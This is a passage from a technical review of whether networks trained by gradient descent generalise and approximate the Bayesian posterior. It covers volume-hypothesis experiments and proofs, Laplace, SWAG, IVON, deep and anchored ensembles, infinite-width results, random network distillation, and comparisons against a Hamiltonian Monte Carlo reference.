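Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the apparent tie to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to separate zeros from sevens, using 16 images. When each starting weight was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guessing reached 82.8%. With the standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessing hardly changed.

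The large starting weights made the network's raw scores so large that the loss was already tiny once the network predicted all the labels correctly. The gradients then almost vanished and SGD stopped improving. The size of the starting weights doesn't affect guessing, because rescaling a layer's weights in these networks rescales the scores without changing the predicted class.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already classified every training image correctly. Further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. After fitting the training examples, SGD keeps pushing the decision boundary away from them, while guess and check accepts any network that classifies them correctly. Greater width improved results with SGD but not with guess and check. Greater depth worsened results with guess and check, and either worsened them or made no difference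 with SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture.

These experiments used at most 32 training examples, because a random labelling of 32 examples with two classes is correct only about once in four billion tries. This difference in size is one reason the results need not contradict those of Mingard and colleagues, who used 10,000 images. The two studies also conditioned on different events. In Mingard and colleagues' squared-error experiment, the posterior gives more weight to outputs near +1 or −1, which already keeps the training examples away from the decision boundary, whereas guess and check requires only the correct sign.

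### Proofs on both sides

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for one kind of wide network. The network has to recover a low-rank matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. It represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, optionally with a nonlinear function between them. A 5 × 5 matrix of rank one, for example, has 25 entries but only 9 degrees of freedom, so 15 weighted sums can be enough for a method that looks for low rank.

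As the network gets wider, however, a product of random weight matrices approaches a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. Under that prior, the 15 measured combinations give no information about the remaining 10. The posterior probability of generalising well therefore approaches the prior probability, and for Gaussian weights the difference shrinks as one over the square root of the width. In the limit, guess and check does no better than drawing random weights and ignoring the data. Gradient descent provably recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear network, so here training and the posterior give very different results.

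The theorem assumes a nonlinearity that is symmetric about the origin, such as tanh, which excludes the common ReLU. It also fixes the training loss at which guessing stops, so it leaves open whether a stricter threshold at each width would help. Its guarantee for gradient descent requires starting weights far smaller than typical draws from the prior, so part of gradient descent's advantage comes from where it starts.

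Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for linear networks with a suitably normalised prior and a rank-one target, the probability that guess and check fails to generalise falls as one over the depth. This is because a product of many random matrices is close to a rank-one matrix, which matches the rank of the target.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, provide the most general proof in favour of the hypothesis. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth K, with weights drawn uniformly from all the bounded settings that fit N training examples to a given precision. If a smaller network of width w and depth k can represent the true function, the probability of a wrong prediction on new data is at most of order

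w k W K / N,

up to logarithmic factors. A larger network can imitate the smaller one in a vast number of ways, and these settings fill far more volume than the ones that fit the data but generalise badly. Earlier proofs of this kind required weights from a discrete set or other restrictions. The new one allows continuous weights and also covers datasets in which some labels are wrong.

The bound grows with the width W, so it is uninformative for very wide networks trained on a fixed amount of data, where Alexander and colleagues found failure. For a small network of width 10 and depth 2 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the bound becomes informative only beyond about 200,000 examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms. That is far fewer than the large network's roughly ten million parameters, but far more than the number of examples used in the experiments on guessing.

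### Measuring volumes directly

Physicists have methods for estimating volumes too small to find by random guessing. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one to a small network that separates points on spirals. Among the networks with no training errors, the kind that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several larger tasks. The 2026 journal version reports that the states with the largest volume at low training loss generally outperformed those that SGD reached, especially in narrow networks. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

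This result supports the volume hypothesis but counts against the idea that SGD samples the posterior, because it implies that a typical posterior draw would generalise better than a trained network. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* describes a stronger case. In networks that memorise their training data long before they generalise, gradient-based optimisers can get trapped at solutions that generalise badly, even though solutions that generalise better fill more volume.

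Training can also favour solutions that a uniform draw would almost never select. According to the review *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), typical solutions of a simple network with binary weights are isolated and far apart, but rare, dense clusters of solutions attract many local search methods and generalise well.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of the region around a trained network's weights where its predictions change by no more than a small threshold. They measured how far this region extends in random directions. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability that random starting weights land in the region is one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

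Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with an added incentive to do badly on a held-out set of images. This "poisoned" network ended in a smaller volume than a normally trained one, as the volume hypothesis predicts, although its volume had been larger for much of training. The comparison links volume to generalisation but not to how often training finds a region, because the two networks had different training objectives. The volume estimates are also uncertain, because in so many dimensions a few unusually long directions contain most of the volume, and random directions tend to miss them. They do not know how close their estimates came to the true values.

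They distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is that training samples from the posterior, which they consider probably false for real networks. The weaker version is only that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, and it leaves the spread within the region unspecified. A quadratic loss shows why the strong version fails. Suppose the loss has curvatures 1 and 100 in two directions, starting points have variance 1 in each direction, and full-gradient descent takes small steps whose learning rates add up to 0.05. The variances across runs are then about 0.9 and 0.00005, a ratio of about 20,000, while the posterior variances differ by a factor of 100. The mismatch grows exponentially with further training.

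### Binary networks with 30, 300 and 600 examples

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the experiments against the hypothesis used very small datasets and those in favour used large ones. They tested dataset sizes in between, using networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Such a network has a finite number of settings, but even the smallest model, with 75,958 weights, has too many to list.

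They estimated how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, using the Wang–Landau algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Start with the same estimated count for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights. If the estimated count is g for the old accuracies and g′ for the new ones, accept the change with probability g/g′, or always if g is larger.
3. Multiply the estimated count for the current accuracies by a factor above 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
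4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue, until the factor is very close to 1.

The final estimates are proportional to the true counts, because the walk visits rare and common accuracies equally often only when this holds. Several walks covered overlapping ranges and exchanged states, and the longest computation took 645 hours.

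Pakman and colleagues used three architectures and two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They took the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors as the result of random sampling. They compared this accuracy with those of SGD and full-batch gradient descent, both adapted to binary weights. The table gives SGD's advantage over random sampling in percentage points.

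| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

For the base network on MNIST, increasing the number of examples from 30 to 600 raised accuracy from 28.5% to 75.0% with random sampling and from 55.9% to 81.7% with SGD. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate. This would explain why Peleg and Hein saw a large advantage for SGD and Yang and colleagues did not. It also fits the close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images.

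The numbers only partly support this account. Most of the decline happens between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, three of the six gaps grow slightly, though by less than the variation between SGD runs. At 600 examples, gradient training with or without minibatches is still ahead by 5 to 14 points, so the claim that the gap closes is an extrapolation.

The gap in accuracy also has to shrink as both methods approach 100%, so the ratio of their errors is a useful second measure. On MNIST with 30 examples, random sampling made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent. With 600 examples, it made 1.9 to 2.2 times as many, so gradient descent's advantage grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell for all three networks.

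Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary weights are a further limitation, because the space of continuous weights may have a different geometry. The effect of width is also unsettled. Wider networks improved random sampling in this study, made no difference in Peleg and Hein's, and weakened the advantage of large-volume states in Yang and colleagues'.

### One draw does not show the spread

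Even if every training run ended in an exact draw from the posterior, a single trained network would still be a point estimate, because it is only one draw. This is already true of guess and check, since accepting the first random network that fits the data is, as Alexander and colleagues point out, equivalent to drawing once from the posterior.

In the running example of 100 observations, an exact posterior draw is x̄ plus a random error with standard deviation 0.1. Someone who sees only the draw cannot determine x̄ or the standard deviation. The draw is also a worse estimate of θ than x̄. Its squared error, averaged over the posterior, is 0.02, compared with 0.01 for x̄.

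Suppose a classifier's posterior puts 70% of its probability on functions that label a certain picture "cat" and 30% on functions that label it "dog". Two functions drawn independently from this posterior would disagree about the picture 42% of the time, but a single function may show no sign of this uncertainty.

Test accuracy does not show how much the predicted labels vary between runs either. Pakman and colleagues found that, as the training set grows, the networks that fit it concentrate in a narrower range of test accuracies, so the accuracy of one sampled network becomes a good guide to the accuracy of the next. But two networks that are each right on 75% of 10,000 test images each make 2,500 errors, which may be on largely different images. Mingard and colleagues could measure how the labels vary because they trained the same network up to a million times. When they discuss practical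 uses for uncertainty, they recommend averaging several runs rather than relying on one.

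## Building a distribution from optimised networks: ensembles and local approximations

An optimiser returns a single setting of the weights, so representing parameter uncertainty requires a further step. Local methods fit a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, around the point where training ended. Sommer and Rügamer describe these methods as replacing inference with an easier optimisation problem, typically centred on one local MAP estimate. Ensemble methods train several networks and use the differences between them to estimate uncertainty.

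### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the MAP estimate θ̂ and replaces the posterior with the Gaussian that a quadratic loss would give, which has mean θ̂ and covariance A⁻¹/N. In the running example of 100 observations, the approximation is exact.

In a network, the Hessian A can have negative eigenvalues at the point where training stopped, and then no such Gaussian exists. The linearised version, which Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, trace to David MacKay's work in 1992, avoids this problem. Let J(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, taken at θ̂. The method replaces the network f with

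f(θ̂, x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂),

which is linear in θ. The inverse covariance of the weights is then

Λ = Σₙ bₙ J(xₙ)ᵀJ(xₙ) + P,

where bₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output (1 for Gaussian noise of variance 1) and P is the inverse covariance of the prior. Λ is positive definite whenever the prior is a proper Gaussian and no bₙ is negative. Parameter uncertainty contributes a variance of J(x*) Λ⁻¹ J(x*)ᵀ to the prediction at a new input x*.

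These formulas use only the loss and the gradients at θ̂, so they describe one basin. In the earlier two-basin posterior, if a run ended in the basin with 21% of the probability, the formulas would give a Gaussian for that basin and leave out the other 79%.

The Laplace approximation can also be poor within the basin where it is fitted. Suppose a model predicts the mean of 100 observations as w², the sample mean is zero, the noise has variance 1 and w has a Gaussian prior of variance 1. The posterior is nearly proportional to exp(−50w⁴), with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The data term has no curvature at w = 0, so the Laplace approximation is the same as the prior, with a standard deviation of 1. Its linearised predictions instead understate the uncertainty. The gradient of w² is zero at w = 0, so they give the predicted mean no uncertainty, although its posterior standard deviation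 is about 0.05.

For a network with 11 million weights, Λ has about 10¹⁴ entries. Practitioners therefore often keep only its diagonal, the blocks for each layer, or the part for the last layer, and so discard correlations between weights.

### SWAG

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), which Wesley Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates the width from SGD's own movements. After ordinary training, SGD continues at a fairly high constant learning rate and saves the weights at regular intervals, typically once per pass through the data. SWAG computes the mean θ̄ of these snapshots and the variance of each weight. It also stores the last r deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix D, with r often about 20. A sample is

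θ = θ̄ + V^½ z₁/√2 + D z₂/√(2(r − 1)),

where V is the diagonal matrix of variances and z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian vectors. The term with V gives each weight its own spread, the term with D adds correlations, and each supplies half of the covariance.

SWAG assumes that the spread of late SGD iterates resembles that of the posterior. But the spread of the iterates depends on the learning rate and the batch size. In the running example with single-observation batches, SWAG would match the posterior only at a learning rate of about 0.02.

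SWAG also misses uncertainty in directions that the data do not constrain. Suppose the earlier model, which estimates a mean as a + b with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on each parameter, has 100 observations with noise of variance 1. Under the posterior, a + b has a variance of 1/100.5, and a − b keeps its prior variance of 2. The data in every minibatch contribute the same gradient to a and b, so SGD never spreads out along a − b, and SWAG assigns that direction a variance of zero. The snapshots also normally lie in one basin, because they come from a single run.

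### Variational learning with IVON

Variational inference chooses a family of distributions q and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, gives the usual objective, which is to minimise the average of

log q(θ) − log [p(D | θ) p(θ)]

over draws of θ from q. This average differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior only by the constant log p(D), so nobody has to compute p(D).

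IVON (improved variational online Newton), published by Yuesong Shen and colleagues in 2024, makes this nearly as simple as running the optimiser Adam. The distribution q is a Gaussian with a mean m and a separate variance σ² for each weight. At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws weights θ from q.
2. It computes the minibatch gradient ĝ of the average loss at θ, without the prior.
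3. It estimates the curvature for each weight as ĥ = ĝ(θ − m)/σ².
4. It updates running averages g and h of the gradient and the curvature, with a small correction that keeps h positive.
5. It sets m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ) and σ² = 1/(N(h + δ)).

Here α is the learning rate and δ the weight decay, which equals 1/(Nτ²) for a prior of variance τ². ĥ estimates the curvature because, for Gaussian θ, the average of ĝ(θ − m)/σ² equals the average slope of the gradient. In the running example the curvature is 1, so σ² settles near 0.01. Minibatch noise makes ĥ fluctuate but does not bias it, because the choice of observations is independent of θ − m. The learned variance therefore does not depend on the batch size the way SWAG's does.

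IVON averages the curvature over q, whereas the Laplace approximation uses the curvature at one point. In the model that predicts w², the average curvature of the data term is 6σ², so σ² must satisfy σ² = 1/(600σ² + 1). The solution is σ² = 0.04, which gives a standard deviation of 0.2, close to the posterior's 0.22.

Giving each weight a separate variance causes errors when weights are correlated. For the model a + b, IVON gives each parameter a variance of 1/101. The variances of a − b and a + b are then both about 0.02, which is a hundredth of the true value for a − b and twice the true value for a + b. As with constant-rate SGD, the divergence penalises a distribution more for being too wide than for being too narrow, so the narrow direction a + b limits the width in both parameters.

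The same property keeps q in one basin. If the two basins of the posterior are well separated, a q that matched the posterior perfectly inside the larger basin and put no mass on the smaller one would have a divergence of −log 0.79, or 0.24. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both would also cover the nearly empty region between them. If training starts in the smaller basin, q can stay there, at a divergence of −log 0.21, or 1.56. Kim proposes matching the gradients of the two log densities instead, which can reduce this tendency to miss modes. But the convergence proof assumes a family that can represent the posterior, and a single Gaussian can do that only if the posterior is Gaussian.

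### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from independent random starting weights, usually with different minibatch orders, and averages their predictions. For regression, each network often predicts both a mean and a noise variance. The ensemble's predictive variance is then the average of the noise variances plus the variance of the means across networks.

In the running example, every ensemble member lands on x̄, so the variance of the means is zero and the predictive variance is 1, compared with 1.01 under the posterior. More members would not help, since the loss has a single minimum. When an ensemble in a larger model does have spread, the spread comes from what the data leave undetermined. In the model a + b, training without weight decay fits a + b to the data and leaves a − b at its random starting value. The variance of a − b is 2, as it should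 be, if the starting weights are drawn from the prior. The variance of a is then 0.5 in the ensemble and 0.5025 under the posterior, but the variance of a + b in the ensemble is zero.

Stopping before convergence leaves some spread even where the data determine the answer. Duvenaud, Maclaurin and Adams showed in 2016 that unconverged SGD can be treated as sampling from an approximate posterior, which is the distribution that the training steps produce from the random starting weights. They estimated how much the steps reduce this distribution's entropy, and used that to estimate a lower bound on log p(D), which can help choose settings such as the stopping time.

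The running example shows how rough the approximation can be. Suppose θ has a prior of variance 1, and each run starts at a draw from it and takes small full-gradient steps on the data term. When the learning rates add up to about 2.31, the variance across runs equals the posterior variance of 1/101. But the runs are centred on 0.90x̄ and the posterior on 0.99x̄, a gap of almost one posterior standard deviation if x̄ = 1. For that value of x̄, the lower bound on log p(D) is highest at a later stopping point, where the variance is about 0.0053, roughly half the posterior's.

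### Sample-then-optimise

In the running example, a small change to the training problem makes the ensemble exact. Each member solves its own randomised version:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise eₙ of variance 1 to each observation xₙ.
2. Draw an anchor θ₀ from the prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ².
3. Minimise ½ Σ(xₙ + eₙ − θ)² + (θ − θ₀)²/(2τ²).

The minimum is at

θ = [Σ(xₙ + eₙ) + θ₀/τ²] / (N + 1/τ²).

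Over repeated draws of the noise and the anchor, its mean is Nx̄/(N + 1/τ²), the posterior mean. The noise gives the numerator a variance of N and the anchor adds τ²/τ⁴ = 1/τ². Dividing their sum by the square of the denominator leaves

1/(N + 1/τ²),

which is the posterior variance. With N = 100 and τ² = 1 this is 1/101. Each optimisation can run to full convergence with a learning rate that falls to zero, because the randomness is in the problem and not in the optimiser.

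The added noise must have the variance that the model assumes, even if the data's variance is different. If the observations have variance 4 but the model assumes 1, adding noise of variance 1 still gives the posterior. Resampling the observations for each ensemble member, as the bootstrap does, would instead give a variance across members of about 0.04, close to the variance of estimates across fresh datasets.

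The method extends to any model that is linear in its parameters, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises it as training on noisy versions of the data with random regularisation. Antorán and colleagues attribute the name "sample-then-optimise" to work from 2010, and *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) traces related ideas to astrophysics.

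*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) studies a simpler version, anchored ensembling, which draws the anchors but leaves the observations unchanged. The ensemble's mean matches the posterior's, but its covariance is Λ⁻¹PΛ⁻¹ instead of Λ⁻¹. In the running example with τ² = 1, its variance is about 1% of the posterior's. Drawing the anchor from a Gaussian of variance 101 would give the correct variance, but choosing that value requires knowing how tightly the data constrain θ, which is rarely possible in a large model.

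The model a + b shows what each ingredient contributes:

| Method, trained to convergence | Variance of a + b | Variance of a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.00995 | 2 |
| Ensemble without weight decay | 0 | 2 |
| Ensemble with weight decay towards zero | 0 | 0 |
| Anchors only | 0.00005 | 2 |
| Anchors and noisy observations | 0.00995 | 2 |

Ordinary weight decay removes the spread in a − b because it pulls every member towards the same point, while anchors pull each member towards its own. Pearce and colleagues prove that anchors alone give the exact posterior for parameters that do not affect the fit to the data but may affect new predictions. They argue that anchored ensembles come close to the posterior because the data barely constrain many directions in a network's parameter space. This is plausible far from the training data, but the missing noise matters most near it.

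Antorán and colleagues use sample-then-optimise to draw from the linearised Laplace posterior without storing Λ. They also move the noise from the data term to the anchor, which does not move the minimum. In the running example, the data term then has the same gradient for every observation, so minibatches add no noise. In general, the change reduces gradient noise early in the optimisation, but not always near the end. This lets them apply the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet.

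The samples also help to set the prior, which determines the posterior's width in every direction that the data do not constrain. Antorán and colleagues use the samples to estimate the effective number of parameters that the data determine, then set the prior's inverse variance to this number divided by the squared length of the fitted weights. Repeating these two steps never lowers the probability of the data in a linear Gaussian model, but Antorán and colleagues note that this guarantee does not extend to classifiers.

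### Where sample-then-optimise stops being exact

The runs sample the posterior exactly only if the model is linear, the noise and prior are Gaussian with known variances, and each optimisation converges. The model that predicts w² violates only the first condition. If the sample mean is zero and the prior is flat, the best w² is zero whenever the added noise has a negative average, which happens in half of the runs. Those runs all end at exactly w = 0, although the posterior gives no single point positive probability.

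Even if the sample mean is well above zero, the runs are not posterior draws. The noise moves w² by equal amounts, and converting from w² to w multiplies the density by a factor proportional to |w| that the posterior lacks. Pearce and colleagues mention correcting this by wrapping the optimisation in a Markov chain Monte Carlo procedure, but that takes more computation.

Classification also violates the Gaussian condition, because class labels have no Gaussian noise to reproduce. Antorán and colleagues first replace the linearised classifier's loss with a quadratic, then sample from the resulting Gaussian. The samples are exact for that Gaussian, so the remaining error is that of the Laplace approximation. Pearce and colleagues keep the original loss and randomise only the anchors.

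### Infinitely wide networks

Very wide networks trained by gradient descent in the lazy regime behave as if they were linear in their weights, which makes exact results possible. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) credits the strategy for linear models to Matthews and co-authors (2017). A paper by He and colleagues explains how it applies to a wide network. If only the last layer is trained and the data contain no noise, each trained network is a draw from the posterior of the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). The network learns no features in this case, because its earlier layers stay random.

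Training all layers breaks this match. Let K be the NNGP kernel and Θ the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which governs how training changes the outputs. With one training input x₁ and its outcome y, a network that starts as the function f₀ ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + r [y − f₀(x₁)], where r = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁).

The random start f₀ has covariance K, but r depends on Θ. The result is a posterior draw only if K and Θ are proportional.

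Suppose K is 1 at each of two inputs and 0.5 between them, while Θ is 2 at each and 0.5 between them. After training on the first input, the prediction at the second has the following distribution:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with prior kernel K | 0.5y | 0.75 |
| Deep ensemble, all layers trained | 0.25y | 0.8125 |
| Posterior with prior kernel Θ | 0.25y | 1.875 |

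He and colleagues prove that the variances always fall in this order, although they can be equal. They also show how to turn the ensemble into draws from the posterior with prior kernel Θ. They add a fixed random function to each network, equal to the gradient of the network's initial output multiplied by a fresh random weight vector whose last-layer entries are zero. This function has covariance Θ − K, so adding it raises the covariance of the initial output from K to Θ. When outcomes are noisy, the method also requires anchors and noise on the targets, as in the linear case.

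They checked the result on 20 points from a one-dimensional curve, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Among the ensembles they compared, only the modified one matched the variance of the posterior with kernel Θ. The proof assumes squared-error loss and the lazy regime. The modification also changes the prior kernel from K, which is the kernel a wide network has under a Gaussian prior on its weights, to Θ. Sampling the posterior under that weight prior gives a variance of 0.75 in the table, not 1.875, so "Bayesian" here refers to the linearised network with Θ as its prior kernel.

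The variance of an ensemble also depends on when training stops. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) gives the mean and covariance of wide ensembles at every training time. With one training input, the variance at that input is its initial value multiplied by exp(−2ηΘ(x₁, x₁)t), where η is the learning rate and t the training time. It goes to zero as training continues, as in the running example, whereas a posterior that allows for noisy outcomes keeps some variance there.

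### Random network distillation

In the infinite-width formula for f(x), the outcome y shifts the mean but does not affect the variance. An ensemble's variance therefore depends only on the training inputs, and a method can estimate it without using the outcomes. Random network distillation does this by training one network to predict the outputs of a fixed target network, which has random weights, on the training inputs. The prediction error at a new input measures how unfamiliar that input is.

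Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that, at infinite width, half the expected squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. The initial error is the difference between two independent random networks, so its covariance is 2K, and training reduces it by the same rule that changes an ensemble member. In the numerical example above, the expected squared error is 1.625, twice 0.8125. (One equation in the paper omits the factor of one half, but the proof includes it.)

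A single pair of networks with many outputs is enough to estimate an ensemble's variance, because at infinite width the outputs are independent even though they share hidden layers. Half the mean squared error between the two networks over k outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of k + 1 networks. It follows that the variance estimate from an ensemble of only five networks has a standard deviation of about 71% of the true variance.

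To obtain posterior samples, Zanger and colleagues replace the target with the random function that He and colleagues add to their networks. The error then has the covariance of the posterior with prior kernel Θ, and adding one output's error to an estimate of the posterior mean gives one sample. As a numerical check, they trained small networks on 10 points and found that the gap between distillation errors and ensemble variances shrank as the networks got wider. The proofs assume infinite width, squared error and full-gradient training to convergence. At realistic widths, the shared hidden layers learn features, and the outputs may not stay independent.

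### Ensembles as optimisation over distributions

Infinite-width theory describes networks whose training behaves like a linear problem, and so leaves out the competition between basins. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, cover that case by treating training as a search over distributions Q of parameters. The objective is

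(average of −log p(D | θ) under Q) + λ KL(Q, prior),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At λ = 1 the minimiser is the posterior. At λ = 0 the objective rewards only a good fit, and the steepest descent on it moves each network independently along its own gradient, which is how a deep ensemble trains.

Wild and colleagues prove that, if the loss has countably many minima, the probability that a member of such an ensemble ends at a given minimum equals the share of starting points in that minimum's basin. If 60% of the starting points in the two-basin example lie in the basin with 21% of the posterior probability, 60% of the members end there, all at the same point. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Networks usually have continuous sets of minima, but Wild and colleagues point out that where the members end still depends on the starting distribution.

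When λ is above zero, the KL term pulls each network towards the prior and adds Gaussian noise to its path. At λ = 1, the networks follow Langevin dynamics in parallel, and the distribution of their end points approaches the posterior if the runs are long enough.

Many methods instead make the members of an ensemble repel one another, but repulsion alone does not make the ensemble approximate the posterior. In Wild and colleagues' framework, the repulsion comes from a different penalty, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is large when the members are too similar. An algorithm that combines this penalty with the KL term provably converges to the minimiser of the combined objective, which generally differs from the posterior. Some earlier repulsive ensembles do target the posterior, because their repulsion approximates the spreading effect of the KL term.

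With few members, these differences may barely show. Wild and colleagues ran plain, Langevin and repulsive ensembles of 20 members from the same starting points, on a one-dimensional loss with 2,000 equally deep minima. Sixteen of the 20 members were alone in their basins, and the three ensembles ended in almost the same places. A single member cannot show the width of its basin, even if Langevin noise has given its position the right distribution. Fitting a local Gaussian around each member would supply the width, but the number of members in each basin would still depend on where training started.

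## Measured predictive uncertainty: optimisers against samplers

Ensembles, local approximations and samplers all produce a set of networks whose predictions the user averages, so researchers can compare them on the same test data. Most comparisons only score the predictions against the test outcomes. A few also measure how far the averaged predictions are from those of a long posterior sampling run, used as a reference. A method can score well on the test data even if its predictions are far from the reference.

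### Scores that require only test data

The log predictive density is the average over test cases of

log [(1/K) Σₖ p(y* | x*, θₖ)],

where y* is the observed outcome and θ₁, …, θ_K are the K parameter settings. Higher is better. A case contributes −0.11 if the averaged probability of the correct label is 90%, and −4.6 if it is 1%, so confident errors lower the score a lot. Many papers call this score the test log-likelihood.

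Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated classifier labels test images with 80% confidence, about 80% of those labels are correct. The expected calibration error is computed by grouping predictions by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

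To test how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs, researchers mix ordinary test images with images from another dataset and rank them all by predictive uncertainty. The usual summary, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

### Why a good score does not establish closeness to the posterior

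Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that the log predictive density estimates how close the predictions are to the process that generates the data. The exact posterior's predictions can differ from that process, so an approximation can raise its score by moving away from the posterior.

In the running example of 100 observations, if a method gives θ a Gaussian distribution with mean x̄ and variance v, its prediction for a new observation has variance 1 + v. If x̄ differs from the true mean by 0.2, which is two posterior standard deviations, the expected score is highest at v = 0.04, four times the posterior variance. If x̄ equals the true mean, the best v is zero, so the point estimate scores better than the posterior.

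A wrong model makes the problem much worse. If the observations have variance 4 but the model assumes 1, the score is highest when v is about 3, which is 300 times the posterior variance. The extra spread in θ makes up for outcome noise that the model leaves out.

The score is also insensitive to parameter uncertainty in this example. With a correct model and a miss of 0.1, the posterior variance of 0.01 is the best possible v, but its advantage over plugging in x̄ is about 0.000025 per test case. That advantage would exceed two standard errors only with about 320,000 test cases.

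Deshpande and colleagues found the same effect with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to late SGD iterates. They fitted a straight line to 500 observations from a curved relationship and tried five learning rates. The exact posterior puts the slope between −1.96 and −1.79 with 95% probability. The learning rate with the highest test score gave the worst approximation of the five, with an interval from −4.46 to 0.74, about thirty times as wide. Someone who tuned SWAG by its test score would therefore not conclude that the slope is negative. In another experiment, with a correct model and ten observations, some artificially widened approximations also scored higher than the exact posterior.

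The other two scores, calibration and detection, are even weaker evidence about the posterior. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several methods that measure an input's distance from the training data among the best for detection, although these use a single network and do not sample a posterior.

Showing that a method is close to the posterior requires a reference for comparison. For classifiers, researchers often report agreement, the share of test inputs for which two methods predict the same label. They also report total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' class probabilities, averaged over the test inputs. A total variation of 0.1 means that turning one method's prediction into the other's requires moving, on average, 10% of the probability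 between classes.

### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, built a reference approximation of the posterior by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with full-data gradients on 512 TPU processors. Their main network was a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps, each a full pass through the data. They ran three chains of 290 samples, which took more than 60 million passes in total, and discarded the first 50 samples of each chain. They presented HMC as a research tool, not a practical method.

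They then compared methods that need less compute with this reference. The deep ensemble had 50 networks, and the SGLD chain made 10,000 passes and kept 900 samples. In the HMC row of the table, agreement and total variation compare one chain with the other two combined.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
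| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% |
| The same with cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

The ensemble came much closer to the reference than a single network did, and closer than variational inference with a separate Gaussian for each weight. On total variation, SGLD is slightly ahead of the ensemble in Izmailov and colleagues' figures, although they write that the ensemble did better. The ensemble of optimised networks was about as close to the reference as SGLD, which was designed to sample the posterior.

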